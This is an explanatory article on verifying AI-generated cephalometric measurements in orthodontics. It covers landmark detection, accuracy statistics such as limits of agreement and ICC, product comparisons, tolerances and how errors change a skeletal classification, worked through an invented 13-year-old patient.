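# Verifying AI-generated orthodontic measurements before treatment planning: clinical practice, automation bias and liability

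## What the software measures and what the clinician decides

Cephalometric analysis measures the jaws, teeth and facial profile on a cephalogram, a standardised X-ray of the head from the side. Orthodontists have used it since 1931 to diagnose patients, plan treatment and follow growth. The first step is to mark anatomical points, called landmarks, and the second is to measure the angles and distances between them. The clinician then compares these measurements with average values.

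For decades, clinicians marked landmarks and calculated measurements by hand with a pencil and protractor. Ordinary cephalometric programs then automated the calculations, but clinicians still marked the landmarks. *Present and Future of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Orthodontics* (Tucci, Gimondo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes those programs from newer AI-based ones, which place the landmarks without the orthodontist's intervention. The clinician uploads an image and receives measurements that may support a decision to extract teeth, steer jaw growth or operate.

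### From the records to the plan

A 13-year-old girl has upper front teeth that stick out. (She and her measurements are invented.) The orthodontist examines her, photographs her face and teeth, and scans her mouth with a small camera to make a 3D model of the tooth crowns. She then has a cephalogram, an X-ray taken while she bites her back teeth together and a frame holds her head with rods in the ears and a support at the bridge of the nose. *Lateral Cephalometric Radiography* (Izzetti, Pisano and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard distances as 1.524 m from X-ray tube to detector and 15 cm from patient to detector. Keeping these distances fixed makes this year's image comparable with next year's. A 5° turn of the head can shift one of the main jaw angles by more than 2° before anyone marks a point.

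She will probably not need a CBCT, a 3D X-ray scan of the jaws and skull. Izzetti and colleagues put its dose at roughly 50–600 microsieverts, compared with 5–20 for a cephalogram, and suggest considering it for cases such as severe asymmetry, impacted canines and jaw surgery planning. If a clinic has a CBCT or a mouth scan, software can also segment the scan into separate teeth, roots or bone.

The orthodontist has to use the measurements to work out whether the patient's front teeth protrude because the teeth are tipped forward, because the lower jaw sits too far back, or both. If the teeth are tipped, braces or aligners may be enough, with or without extractions. If the lower jaw sits too far back and the patient is still growing, another option is an appliance that aims to influence growth.

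Studies disagree about how much the cephalogram adds to that judgement. Izzetti and colleagues review several of them. Devereux and colleagues found that it changed the plan mainly in patients whose lower jaw sat back relative to the upper. Nijkamp and colleagues found no such effect in a common subgroup with protruding upper incisors, and two other studies found little influence on most final decisions. The reviewers attribute the disagreement to differences in case mix, clinician experience and study design, and they favour taking the X-ray selectively. If they are right, a wrong measurement will often do no harm, because the plan would have been the same without it. The girl's case is different because they think the cephalogram is most useful for questions like hers, about whether a problem lies in the teeth or in the jaws.

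### Landmarks, angles and distances

Clinicians base most of the front-to-back diagnosis on four landmarks. S (sella) is the centre of the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. N (nasion) is the front end of the seam between the frontal bone and the nasal bones, at the root of the nose. A is the deepest point of the curve on the front of the upper jaw, between the bony spine under the nose and the incisor sockets. B is the matching point on the lower jaw, between the incisor sockets and the chin.

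The line from S to N represents the base of the skull. SNA is the angle at N between the lines to S and A, so a larger SNA means the upper jaw is further forward. SNB is the corresponding angle for the lower jaw. ANB is SNA minus SNB and gives the position of one jaw relative to the other.

| Measurement | What it describes | Usual norm | Needs a scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNA | Front-to-back position of the upper jaw | 82° ± 2° | No |
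| SNB | Front-to-back position of the lower jaw | 80° ± 2° | No |
| ANB | Upper jaw relative to lower jaw | 2° ± 2° | No |
| IMPA | Tilt of the lower incisors against the lower border of the jaw | 90° ± 5° | No |
| Wits appraisal | Distance between A and B, projected onto the biting plane | About 0 mm in females, −1 mm in males | Yes |

These norms are conventions. The SNA and SNB values come from Cecil Steiner's 1953 analysis, and *The Airway Volume Related to the Maxillo-Mandibular Position Using 3D Analysis* uses them. *Innovative Aesthetic and Functional Orthodontic Planning with Hard and Soft Tissue Analyses* gives 81° ± 3° for SNA and 78° ± 3° for SNB. An SNB of 77° is therefore within the normal range in that paper but low by Steiner's norms.

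IMPA depends on the long axis of a lower incisor, which runs from the biting edge to the end of the root. Automated software is prone to error in locating the root end. In *Accuracy of cephalometric landmark identification on artificial intelligence-based software*, two AI-based programs placed the incisor root ends further back and higher than the reference positions.

### How an image becomes a number and a label

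A landmark program uses a neural network, a large adjustable formula that turns the brightness values of an image into an output. Developers train it on cephalograms on which experts have already marked the landmarks. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the experts' marks and adjusts the formula until the gap is small. *CephRes-MHNet* (Jaheen, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 1,000 radiographs. *Tracing Like a Clinician* (Mohapatra and Mohanty, 2026), a preprint from the software vendor CephTrace, combined three datasets for a total of 1,502 radiographs. The experts' marks contain errors and disagreements, and training passes some of these on to the network.

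For a new patient, a typical program then works like this:

1. It converts the cephalogram into a grid of brightness values of a fixed size.
2. For each landmark the network produces a heatmap, a second grid in which a high value marks a likely position. During training the target was a small round spot centred on the expert's mark, with values that fall off as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the mark and σ sets the width of the spot.
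3. The program takes the peak of the heatmap as the landmark's position. Some programs then cut out a sharper patch of the image around that first estimate and refine it.
4. It converts the position back into coordinates on the original image.

Other networks output the coordinates directly, without a heatmap. Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction*, note that this approach generally needs less time and memory, but that heatmaps have gained prominence because they performed better. A clinic may be unable to find out which design its own product uses. Gürler, Toroglu and Cam (2026), in *Agreement of WebCeph-Based Automated and Expert-Adjusted Cephalometric Analyses*, studied WebCeph, a widely researched web-based product from South Korea, and could not describe its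 architecture or training data because the maker does not publish them.

After the coordinates, nothing in the calculation involves learning. The angle at N follows from school geometry:

SNA = arccos [ (S − N) · (A − N) / (|S − N| × |A − N|) ]

Suppose the software puts the girl's N at (0, 0), S at (−70, −9), A at (−1, −57) and B at (−10, −97), where the first number is millimetres forward of N and the second is millimetres above it. The formula gives an SNA of 81.7° and an SNB of 76.8°, and the difference between them, ANB, is 4.9°. By Steiner's norms, her upper jaw is about where it should be and her lower jaw is too far back.

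The same formula shows why angles need no scale. If the image doubles in size, every length in the fraction doubles, the factor cancels, and the angle does not change. Distances do need a scale, because the software counts pixels and can convert them to millimetres only if the picture contains an object of known length. The X-ray beam also spreads on its way to the detector, so at the standard distances the head appears about a tenth too large. Gürler and colleagues calibrated every method on a ruler visible in the image. If they had set the scale wrongly, all the distances would have been off by the same percentage, but SNA, SNB and ANB would not have changed.

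The skeletal class is assigned last, by comparing the ANB angle with cut-offs. In Class I the jaws are in a normal relation, in Class II the lower jaw is too far back relative to the upper, and in Class III it is too far forward. Mohapatra and Mohanty compare two conventions: Steiner's, in which Class I runs from 0° to 4°, and one they attribute to Ricketts, in which it runs from 2° to 5°. With an ANB of 4.9°, the girl is Class II under the first and Class I under the second, from the same image and landmarks. Borderline cases like hers are common. In their test set, 72 of 151 patients (48%) had an ANB within 2° of the 4° boundary.

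A correctly measured ANB angle can still misrepresent the relationship between the jaws. The angle is larger when nasion lies further back, even if the jaws are in the same position, and it also changes when both jaws are rotated. Clinicians use the Wits appraisal as a cross-check because it doesn't rely on nasion, but it depends on the occlusal plane, which can be hard to draw.

### Where the uncertainty goes

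A heatmap gives some indication of how certain a landmark's position is. A sharp peak suggests that one position fits much better than its neighbours, while a smeared one suggests that many fit about equally well. The software discards this information when it keeps only the peak's coordinates, so the formula gives an angle of 4.9° whether the peak was sharp or smeared. Unless the maker adds a measure of certainty, the clinician cannot tell from the angle how uncertain the landmark positions were.

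Mohapatra and Mohanty sorted predictions into high, medium and low confidence by the spread of the heatmap, and the average error rose from 0.62 mm in the high-confidence group to 0.94 mm in the low-confidence group. The ordering is encouraging, but this is a vendor's own test. The three groups together average about 0.72 mm, well below the 1.04 mm that the same preprint reports as its main result, so the two figures evidently come from different sets of predictions. The developers also used wider target spots when training the model on difficult landmarks, so part of the spread presumably reflects the landmark rather than the clarity of the patient's image.

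Jonkers and colleagues argue that landmark research has pursued accuracy and neglected reliable estimates of uncertainty. They propose conformal prediction, which uses a set of expert-marked images, set aside for this purpose, to measure the network's errors. The method then draws a region around each new prediction, large enough to contain the expert's point at a chosen rate, such as 95%. This guarantee holds on average across patients, and only if new images resemble those set aside. It may not hold at a clinic that uses a different X-ray machine or sees many patients with unusual faces.

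Repeating the analysis does not replace such an estimate. When Gürler and colleagues ran the same images through WebCeph twice, both runs gave identical values for all 21 measurements, so a misplaced landmark would have been in the same wrong place both times.

### Fully automatic and clinician-corrected output

Output is fully automatic when the clinician uses it as the software produces it, and clinician-corrected when a clinician has reviewed the landmarks or boundaries and moved them where needed. Both kinds may come from the same product and look the same in print.

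Gürler and colleagues show how much the distinction matters. They measured 54 cephalograms, from patients with an average age of 15, in four ways:

- by hand, on calibrated prints;
- with Dolphin, a program in which the examiner clicked the landmarks and the software did the calculations;
- with WebCeph, fully automatic;
- with WebCeph after an examiner with ten years' experience had reviewed every landmark and moved the clearly misplaced ones.

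Fully automatic WebCeph differed significantly from one or both of the clinician-placed methods on seven of the 21 measurements, including SNA. After an examiner corrected the points, no significant average differences remained, although the methods still differed for some individual patients. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of correction somewhat, because the examiner was not blinded to the manual and Dolphin results while moving the points, and clinicians have no such results for a new patient.

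Other research supports this, though it leaves more doubt about how much correction helps. *Beyond Landmark Error* (Assiri, Alnami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 comparisons of AI-assisted with conventional measurement, treated the two kinds of output separately, and found that correction reduced some errors but left others. A published accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a clinic that doesn't know which kind of output it describes.

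Verification means checking an output against the image, the patient and the other records before using it in a plan, and moving landmarks is only one part of it. The girl's orthodontist might notice that the printed lower-jaw position does not fit the profile in her photographs. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output or overlook what it misses despite evidence to the contrary, makes verification harder.

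### Measurement, recommendation and decisions that are hard to undo

A recommendation such as "extract two premolars" depends on far more than a measurement such as "ANB is 4.9°". It also depends on crowding, gum health, the profile and what the patient wants. Some software now offers such recommendations as well as measurements. *Artificial intelligence in orthodontics* (Chandio, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of models that predict whether a patient needs extractions, with a pooled sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%. The models therefore missed about three in ten of the patients whom the reference standard marked for extraction, and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. These pooled figures deserve little weight because the underlying studies varied so much. The studies also used past records and did not test whether such advice improves decisions.

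The evidence on measurement is stronger but incomplete. Chandio and colleagues place landmark detection and CBCT segmentation among the best-tested uses of AI in orthodontics. But no application met their criteria for higher clinical maturity, because too little prospective research has tested the tools in patient care.

Measuring and recommending are not always clearly separate. Tucci and colleagues describe a network that assigns the skeletal class directly from the image without using landmarks, so the clinician has no points to inspect. Aligner software produces a set-up, a digital model of the planned final tooth positions, which is a proposed treatment even though it looks like a measurement of the teeth. Tucci and colleagues write that clinicians must evaluate such suggestions before accepting them.

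Some mistakes in a treatment plan are harder to reverse than others. If an aligner moves a tooth slightly too far, the orthodontist can usually order another to move it back. An extracted premolar does not grow back. Jaw surgery cuts and repositions bone, so undoing it would take a second operation with its own risks. Lost time is easier to overlook. If the girl's orthodontist accepts "Class I" at 13 and looks again at 16, most of her growth may be over, leaving only the options of disguising the jaw discrepancy by moving teeth or correcting it surgically.

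## Setting a tolerance for error in automated cephalometric measurements

A tolerance is the largest measurement error an orthodontist will accept for a specific decision, such as whether to extract teeth or postpone treatment. To apply one, the orthodontist has to know how far the software's value is likely to be from an expert's in a single patient, and most published accuracy figures don't show this.

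The studies all compare the software's output with a reference tracing of the same cephalograms by one or more experts. This reference also contains error, so every figure below reflects both the software's mistakes and the experts'.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Mean radial error is the average distance between the software's landmarks and the expert's. If the software puts a point 3 mm too far forward and 4 mm too low, the radial error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 mm. *Evaluation of Accuracy and Reproducibility of an AI-Based Cephalometric Landmark Detection Software* (El Merouani-Drissi, Ben-Mohimd and colleagues, 2026) compared WebCeph's uncorrected positions for 20 landmarks on each of 100 cephalograms with expert positions. The mean radial error was 3.16 mm. The median was lower, at 2.46 mm, because a few very large errors, the worst of them 22.88 mm, pulled up the mean.

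Researchers often also report the share of landmarks within 2 mm of the expert's position, which was 42.5% in this study. Gürler and colleagues cite earlier research on automated landmarking with shares of 58% to 72%. Part of the gap may be because El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues expressed every position as a distance from sella. Each tracing apparently used its own sella, so one misplaced sella would have shifted all the other landmarks on that image.

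A clinician can't work out the error in an angle from either figure, because the error depends on the direction in which the landmark is misplaced. In the hypothetical 13-year-old girl, point A lies 57 mm below nasion. Moving it 2 mm forward raises SNA by 2.0°, while moving it 2 mm down changes SNA by less than 0.1°.

For angles, most studies report the mean difference, which is the average signed gap between software and reference. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel out. If the software reads SNB 4° too high in one patient and 4° too low in the next, the mean difference is zero even though both measurements are wrong.

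Many studies add an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It usually lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much of the variation in a set of measurements comes from real differences between patients. In simplified form:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from disagreement)

The same software error can produce a different ICC depending on how much the patients vary. Suppose the disagreement between software and expert has a standard deviation of 2°. If the patients' angles have a standard deviation of 4°, the ICC is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.80, which researchers usually call good. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 2°, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50, which they call poor.

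In El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues' check on their own experts, two orthodontists placed landmarks 1.53 mm apart on average, yet the ICC was 0.988. Landmark coordinates are spread over a whole head, so a disagreement of 1.5 mm hardly lowers the ICC. The consistency version of the ICC also ignores constant offsets, so software that reads every SNA 3° too high could still score close to 1. Assiri and colleagues point out that several studies don't specify which version they used.

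Limits of agreement come from the differences in individual patients:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

For about 95% of new patients, the difference should fall between the limits, if the differences roughly follow a bell curve and the patients resemble those in the study. The limits are the only one of the five figures that a clinician can compare directly with a tolerance for one patient.

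These limits of agreement are calculated to contain about 95% of cases however poor the agreement is, so agreement should be judged by their width. *Evaluating the accuracy of automated cephalometric analysis based on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that more than 90% of cases lay within the limits and treats this as a sign of consistency, but its limits for SNA ran from −3.25° to 8.26°.

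### Results for fully automatic software

In their October 2026 review, Assiri and colleagues did not pool the results of the 20 studies. An average difference would not have shown whether a measurement is acceptable in an individual patient, and too few studies reported compatible figures that could show this. They rated the risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in a study's design distorted its result, as low in one study, unclear in 18 and high in one. Their results table gives limits of agreement for SNA, SNB and ANB from only two studies.

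One of those two, by Lee, Bae and Noh (2023), is also the low-risk study. They ran 84 cephalograms, from patients with an average age of 11, through four products without correcting the landmarks. The products have had at least three years to change since then, so the figures describe only the versions tested. They are still the clearest illustration of how a small average error can hide large individual errors. The table gives the expert's value minus the software's, rounded to a tenth of a degree, with the limits of agreement in brackets.

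| Product | SNA | SNB | ANB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellmatiQ | −0.2° (−4.8 to 4.5) | 0.2° (−3.7 to 4.2) | −0.4° (−2.8 to 1.9) |
| CephX | 0.1° (−3.3 to 3.5) | 0.3° (−3.0 to 3.6) | −0.2° (−2.4 to 2.0) |
| AudaxCeph | −0.4° (−5.0 to 4.3) | −0.2° (−4.2 to 3.9) | −0.2° (−1.9 to 1.5) |
| WebCeph | −1.3° (−6.7 to 4.1) | −0.2° (−4.5 to 4.0) | −1.1° (−4.0 to 1.8) |

The mean difference between WebCeph's SNB and the expert's was a quarter of a degree. But the limits of agreement were so wide that, if the differences followed a bell curve, the software was more than 2° away from the expert in roughly one patient in three. Lee and colleagues used human error to derive tolerances of 1.84° for SNA, 1.66° for SNB and 1.21° for ANB. No product was interchangeable with the experts on all three angles.

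Every product had its narrowest limits for ANB. This is because ANB doesn't use sella, and a misplaced nasion shifts SNA and SNB in the same direction, so part of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. By the same bell-curve calculation, AudaxCeph's ANB would have been more than 2° off in about one patient in 50.

WebCeph's limits for SNB were almost as far apart in two other studies as in Lee and colleagues, and somewhat closer together in a third. Applying the formula above to the standard deviations of the differences listed by Assiri and colleagues gives limits of −4.4° to 4.5° for Duran and colleagues (2023), −4.7° to 5.0° for Çoban and colleagues (2022) and −4.8° to 2.2° for Gupta and colleagues (2024).

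The review's table also shows a pattern not discussed in the text. Twelve of the studies give an average ANB difference for fully automatic WebCeph. In 11 of them, WebCeph's readings were higher than the reference by an average of 0.3° to 2.4°, which made patients look more Class II than the experts' measurements did. Subtracting a degree from every reading would remove the average error but leave the scatter, which was almost 3° in either direction in Lee and colleagues' study.

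More recent tests of WebCeph are inconclusive. In Gürler and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the average difference from manual tracing exceeded 2° or 2 mm for eight of the 21 measurements. ANB was 0.9° too high, in line with the older studies. Errors were much larger for the soft-tissue profile angles, averaging 5.6° for the angle between nose and upper lip and 8.6° for the angle between lower lip and chin.

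### Why one product does well in one study and badly in another

*Assessment of the quality of different commercial providers using artificial intelligence* (Kunz, Stellzig-Eisenhauer and colleagues, 2023) compared four products with human experts. The averages from one product, WebCeph, were within 0.3° of the experts' for SNA, SNB and ANB. Baig and colleagues (2024) found that WebCeph overestimated SNA by 4.7°, SNB by 2.3° and ANB by 2.4°. Assiri and colleagues' review includes both studies.

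The two studies differed in at least three ways. WebCeph's maker runs it on its own servers and updates it continuously, so the two teams may well have tested different versions. Baig and colleagues used 63 cephalograms and included children who still had some milk teeth, while Kunz and colleagues drew 50 at random from an archive of 3,000 and analysed about 47. Kunz and colleagues' reference was the median of 12 examiners, which evens out individual habits, whereas Baig and colleagues used the median of two tracings.

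Most of the gap must come from WebCeph rather than the reference, though. Baig and colleagues ran two other products on the same images against the same reference, and both came within 0.7° of it on all three angles. The cause is either the version of WebCeph they used or how it handled those images, but neither study was designed to separate these explanations.

WebCeph did well on average in Kunz and colleagues' study, but this result is also less reassuring about individual patients. The confidence intervals around WebCeph's averages for SNA and SNB were about twice as wide as those for another product, DentaliQ.ortho, on the same images. With equal numbers of images, a wider interval means more scatter from patient to patient, so WebCeph's individual errors were larger.

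The newest studies disagree in the same way. *Evaluating a cost-effective, web-based AI platform for lateral cephalometric analysis* (Eldeeb, Yacout and colleagues, 2025) compared WebCeph with manual digital tracing on 57 images. The averages for SNA, SNB and ANB differed by less than 0.9°, and the ICC was above 0.8 for 17 of 18 measurements. The paper does not report limits of agreement, so it is unclear how much the two methods differed on individual images.

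*Clinical Reliability of AI-Based Cephalometric Analysis Using WebCeph* (Azari-Mehr, Bisbal-Puchades and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from a test of the product on 100 images in December 2025. On average, SNA was 3.1° and SNB 3.4° too high, while ANB was only 0.3° off. The researchers suggest that WebCeph misplaced sella or nasion, which would move both SNA and SNB together. They could not find a version number in the interface or documentation, so another team could not repeat the test on the same software.

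Their figures for individual patients need caution. For each of SNA, SNB and ANB, they report the same standard deviation, to two decimals, for the differences between methods as for the manual measurements. This looks like a copying error, and the limits of agreement depend on that standard deviation. Their ICC of 0.01 for another angle, FMA, is also incompatible with the fairly narrow limits they report for it. The averages are usable, but a clinic should not base a tolerance on the limits of agreement.

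Some apparent errors are differences in definition. FMA is the angle between the lower border of the jaw and a line from the ear canal to the eye socket. On Eldeeb and colleagues' images, a second product, Carestream, gave an FMA 5.0° higher than the reference and an IMPA 5.0° lower. Both angles use the lower border of the jaw, but when Carestream measured that border against the S–N line, using gonion and a point on the chin, it differed from the reference by only 0.3°. The program probably drew a different line for the lower border when it calculated FMA and IMPA. A clinician who compared those values with the usual norms would be misled by 5°, even if every landmark were in the right place.

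### Landmarks and patients with larger errors

Errors concentrate at particular landmarks. *Accuracy of cephalometric landmark identification on artificial intelligence-based software* compared WebCeph and CephNinja with two orthodontists at 17 points. Besides the incisor root ends, both programs differed significantly from the orthodontists at three landmarks:

- porion, the upper edge of the ear canal, which helps define the horizontal line used for FMA;
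- gonion, the corner of the lower jaw, which many jaw lengths and the slope of the lower border depend on;
- basion, a point at the base of the skull where the spinal cord enters.

People also find gonion hard to locate, because the corner of the jaw is a smooth curve and the left and right sides of the jaw overlap on a side view, often without matching exactly.

Measurements that rely on gonion are less accurate as a result. In Duran and colleagues' study, WebCeph overestimated the length of the body of the lower jaw by an average of 8.3 mm compared with the reference, with a standard deviation of 8.5 mm. These figures give limits of agreement from about 8 mm too short to 25 mm too long. WebCeph also overestimated the height of the rear part of the jaw by 4.5 mm. In Gürler and colleagues' later study, it underestimated the length from gonion to the chin by 2.8 mm, so a clinic cannot assume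 that the error is always in the same direction.

*Influence of head positioning errors* (2025) tested three products on 20 cephalograms with the head correctly positioned and 20 with it turned or tilted. According to the abstract, positional errors "drastically reduced measurement accuracy", but the detailed results are more mixed. All three products agreed poorly with the expert on the length of the lower jaw when the head was badly positioned. However, one of them, Ceph Assistant, had an ICC of only 0.12 for that length even when the head was straight.

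The researchers also counted how often the software put a measurement in the same category as the expert, such as a normal or receding lower jaw. With bad positioning, this share rose from 65% to 74% for WebCeph and from 81% to 89% for AudaxCeph, but fell from 76% to 71% for Ceph Assistant. Bad positioning is an implausible reason for the two increases. A likelier one is that the two groups contained different patients, and with 20 in each, a few easy or hard cases can change the percentages.

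Comparing the software's measurements with an expert's also doesn't detect distortion in the X-ray. If a turned head changes SNB on the image, the expert and the software both measure the changed angle, so their agreement doesn't show that the measurement is correct for the patient.

There is little or no evidence for several groups of patients because the researchers excluded them. Baig and colleagues left out patients with cleft lip or palate, marked asymmetry or earlier orthodontic treatment. Gürler and colleagues left out children under 12 and patients with craniofacial anomalies, missing or impacted teeth, or metal that could hide a landmark. Their accuracy figures therefore can't be applied to a patient with a repaired cleft, or to a progress X-ray taken with braces on. The software plausibly does worst in these patients, since their anatomy or appliances differ most from ordinary training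 images, but these studies don't measure how much worse.

CephX's limits for SNB were only slightly wider in a study of children than in a study of older patients. Jeon and Lee (2021) tested CephX on patients with an average age of 24 and found limits of −3.3° to 2.6°. Lee, Bae and Noh's patients averaged 11 years, and the limits were −3.0° to 3.6°. The comparison is weak because the two teams used different examiners and probably different versions of the software. It doesn't support the idea that front-to-back angles are much less reliable in children, and it doesn't show how well the software works for very young patients or for measurements of erupting teeth.

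Some researchers also excluded images after running the software. Mercier and colleagues (2024) excluded 25 of 433 images because WebCeph could not recognise the image or place the landmarks adequately. Assiri and colleagues rated that study at high risk of bias for this reason. Gürler and colleagues excluded 13 of 67 eligible images because at least one measurement was statistically extreme. They planned this rule in advance but acknowledge that it may have removed the harder cases. Clinics have to treat those patients too, so they should expect somewhat larger errors than these studies report.

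### Experts disagree as well

None of this would count against the software if clinicians were equally inconsistent. Their tracings do vary more than the term "reference tracing" suggests. The two orthodontists in El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues' study placed landmarks an average of 1.53 mm apart. *Reproducibility of AI in Cephalometric Landmark Detection* (Fracchia, Bignotti and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human errors exceeded 2 mm at difficult points such as gonion and the lower edge of the eye socket.

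One examiner's measurements of the same images can also differ. In Gürler and colleagues' study, the examiner measured the angle between the upper and lower incisors once by hand and once in Dolphin, and the averages were 122.8° and 128.3°. The study describes the two methods as statistically comparable because a gap of 5.5° was not significant in a sample of that size. A difference that is not statistically significant can still be clinically important, whether or not the comparison involves software. WebCeph's average, 126.3°, lay between the examiner's two averages.

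The software is more repeatable than an orthodontist. In an older study, *Comparison of AI-assisted cephalometric analysis and orthodontist-performed digital tracing analysis* (Bor, Çınarsoy Ciğerim and Kotan, 2024), an orthodontist and three products measured 30 images twice, a month apart. The products' angles did not change significantly, while the orthodontist's SNA and FMA did. The lengths measured by WebCeph and WeDoCeph changed significantly for some patients, possibly because a person had to set the scale each time. CephX set its own scale, and its lengths hardly changed.

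Fracchia and colleagues had WebCeph and an orthodontist with 25 years' experience each trace the same cephalogram ten times. WebCeph's points generally varied less between tracings, but the difference was significant at only one of 18 landmarks, the back end of the hard palate. One good image from one adult is weak evidence, but repeatable output does remove fatigue and daily variation as sources of error.

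Speed is the other advantage. Assiri and colleagues note that AI can find the landmarks in less than a minute. *A comparative evaluation of concordance and speed* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that WebCeph was significantly faster than manual tracing, but that uncorrected WebCeph was the least reliable of the four methods in the study. Correcting the landmarks uses some of the time saved.

A fair test compares the difference between software and expert measurements with the difference between two experts' measurements. El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues found that WebCeph was about twice as far from the experts (3.16 mm) as the experts were from each other (1.53 mm). Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to three angles, and none of the four products they tested passed on all three. Human error therefore explains part of the disagreement in these studies, but probably not all of it.

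### Is 2 mm or 2° a sensible tolerance?

Most researchers who set a tolerance use 2 mm for distances and 2° for angles, but many set none. In Assiri and colleagues' review, 12 of the 20 studies did not define a numerical limit, and six of the other eight used 2 mm and 2° or something close. Lee and colleagues based their tolerance on human error. Kunz and colleagues called a product good if its average was within 0.5° of the experts' and the standard deviation of the differences was below 1.5°. A standard deviation of 1.5° still allows individual errors of almost 3° in either direction.

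The origin of the convention is hard to trace. Gürler and colleagues adopted it because earlier comparison studies had used it, and they describe such thresholds as "largely empirical". They do not base it on treatment results, such as evidence that plans begin to go wrong once an angle is more than 2° off.

There are practical reasons to keep the two-millimetre limit. It is not far above the distance between two experts' placements of the same landmark, so experts would fail a much stricter limit too. A shared limit also makes studies easier to compare.

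A tolerance of 2 mm or 2° is hard to defend as a rule for treating patients, because it applies one number to very different measurements. In Gürler and colleagues' manual tracings, the standard deviation between patients was 2.2° for ANB and 12.1° for the angle between the incisors. An error of 2° is therefore about as large as a typical difference between one patient and the average in ANB, but hardly matters in the incisor angle. Two millimetres and two degrees are not equivalent either. A 2 mm error in the girl's point A happens to change the angle by about 2°, but the same error in her point B, which is further from nasion, changes it by only 1.2°. If the root end of an incisor is 22 mm from its tip, marking the root end 2 mm too far to one side tilts the measured axis of the tooth by about 5°.

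It makes more sense to base the tolerance on the clinical decision. The software gives the girl an ANB of 4.9°, and by Steiner's convention Class II begins above 4°. An error of 0.9° is enough to change her class, so that is the tolerance for classifying her. If her clinic used WebCeph as it was when Lee and colleagues tested it, an expert's value would probably lie between 0.9° and 6.7°. That range includes 4°, so the fully automatic measurement cannot establish whether she is Class II. For another patient with a reading of 9°, the expert's value would probably lie between 5.0° and 10.8°, all within Class II, so the same software is accurate enough to classify that patient.

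Retracing the girl's image by hand may not settle the question either. Her tolerance of 0.9° is smaller than the 1.21° tolerance for ANB that Lee and colleagues derived from human error, so two competent orthodontists could place her in different classes. Her orthodontist will have to rely on other evidence, such as the Wits appraisal, her profile and the clinical examination.

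## Following a measurement error into the treatment plan

A misplaced landmark affects the patient only if it changes an angle enough to change the diagnosis, and the new diagnosis changes the treatment. The change in angle follows from geometry, and a short calculation gives the chance of a wrong diagnosis. The effect on treatment is harder to establish because orthodontists also examine the patient.

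### From a misplaced landmark to a wrong angle

The same slip changes SNA or SNB more when the landmark is closer to N:

angle error ≈ arctan (displacement / distance from N)

When A or B is misplaced, the change in angle depends on the part of the error at right angles to the line from N. If A is 55 mm from N and B is 95 mm from it, a 2 mm horizontal error in A changes SNA by about 2.1°, and the same error in B changes SNB by about 1.2°. An error in N changes both angles. Placing N 2 mm too far forward lowers ANB by the difference between those two changes, about 0.9°.

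The table gives the exact changes for the 13-year-old girl, whose A and B are each about 2 mm further from N.

| 2 mm slip | SNA | SNB | ANB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A too far forward | +2.0° | none | +2.0° |
| B too far forward | none | +1.2° | −1.2° |
| N too far forward | −1.8° | −1.0° | −0.8° |
| N too low | +1.6° | +1.5° | +0.1° |
| S too high | +1.6° | +1.6° | none |

Smaller errors can add up. If the software places her A 1 mm too far back and her N 1 mm too far forward, her ANB falls from 4.9° to 3.5°, and her classification changes from Class II to Class I by Steiner's cut-off. Each error is half the 2 mm that researchers commonly accept.

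The last two rows help to explain the 2026 WebCeph test by Azari-Mehr and colleagues, in which SNA and SNB were both more than 3° too high while ANB was nearly right. An N about 4 mm too low, or an S about 4 mm too high, would fit their averages much better than their suggestion that the software may have put N too far forward or too high. Either of those errors would lower both angles.

A wrong scale doesn't change the angles but can make the lengths badly wrong. If the software doesn't correct for the enlargement of about 11% at standard X-ray distances, a lower jaw 105 mm long measures 116 mm. A Wits appraisal of 3 mm becomes 3.3 mm, which hardly matters. If the clinic then scales next year's image correctly, the jaw will seem to have shrunk by 11 mm. Clicking carelessly on the ruler in the image also makes the scale wrong. A 1 mm slip changes every length by about 10% with a 10 mm ruler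 and 2.5% with a 40 mm ruler.

### From a wrong angle to a wrong class

We can use the limits of agreement in Lee, Bae and Noh (2023), *Commercial artificial intelligence lateral cephalometric analysis*, to estimate how often WebCeph would put a patient in the wrong class. For ANB, the limits for the expert's value minus the software's were −4.01° and 1.81°. The midpoint is −1.10°, so the software's values were on average 1.1° higher than the expert's. Dividing half the distance between the limits, 2.91°, by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of about 1.5°.

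If the expert measures a patient's ANB as 2°, in the middle of Class I, WebCeph's reading would be 3.1° on average. To exceed the 4° cut-off, the reading has to be more than 0.9° above that average, which is 0.6 standard deviations. Assuming a bell curve, this patient has roughly a 27% chance of a Class II reading.

The calculation assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which Lee and colleagues checked with a statistical test, and that the average error and the scatter are the same at every ANB value. The average error is uncertain because it comes from 84 patients. Across its 95% confidence interval, the result ranges from about 21% to 35%.

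The same calculation works for the other products and for the second orthodontist in the study.

| Who or what measured | Expert 2°, reading above 4° | Expert 3°, reading above 4° | Expert 5°, reading 4° or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second orthodontist | under 1% | 3% | 8% |
| AudaxCeph | 2% | 17% | 8% |
| CephX | 5% | 23% | 14% |
| CellmatiQ | 10% | 32% | 12% |
| WebCeph | 27% | 53% | 8% |

WebCeph's readings are too high on average, so it misses a 5° Class II patient no more often than the second orthodontist does. The same bias makes many Class I patients appear to be Class II.

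The table slightly understates the orthodontists' error, because each of their values is the average of two tracings made a month apart, whereas a clinician normally traces an image once. Adding back the repeat error that Lee and colleagues report widens the limits between the two orthodontists from about ±1.2° to ±1.6°. The second orthodontist's figure then rises from 3% to about 8%, still well below that of any product.

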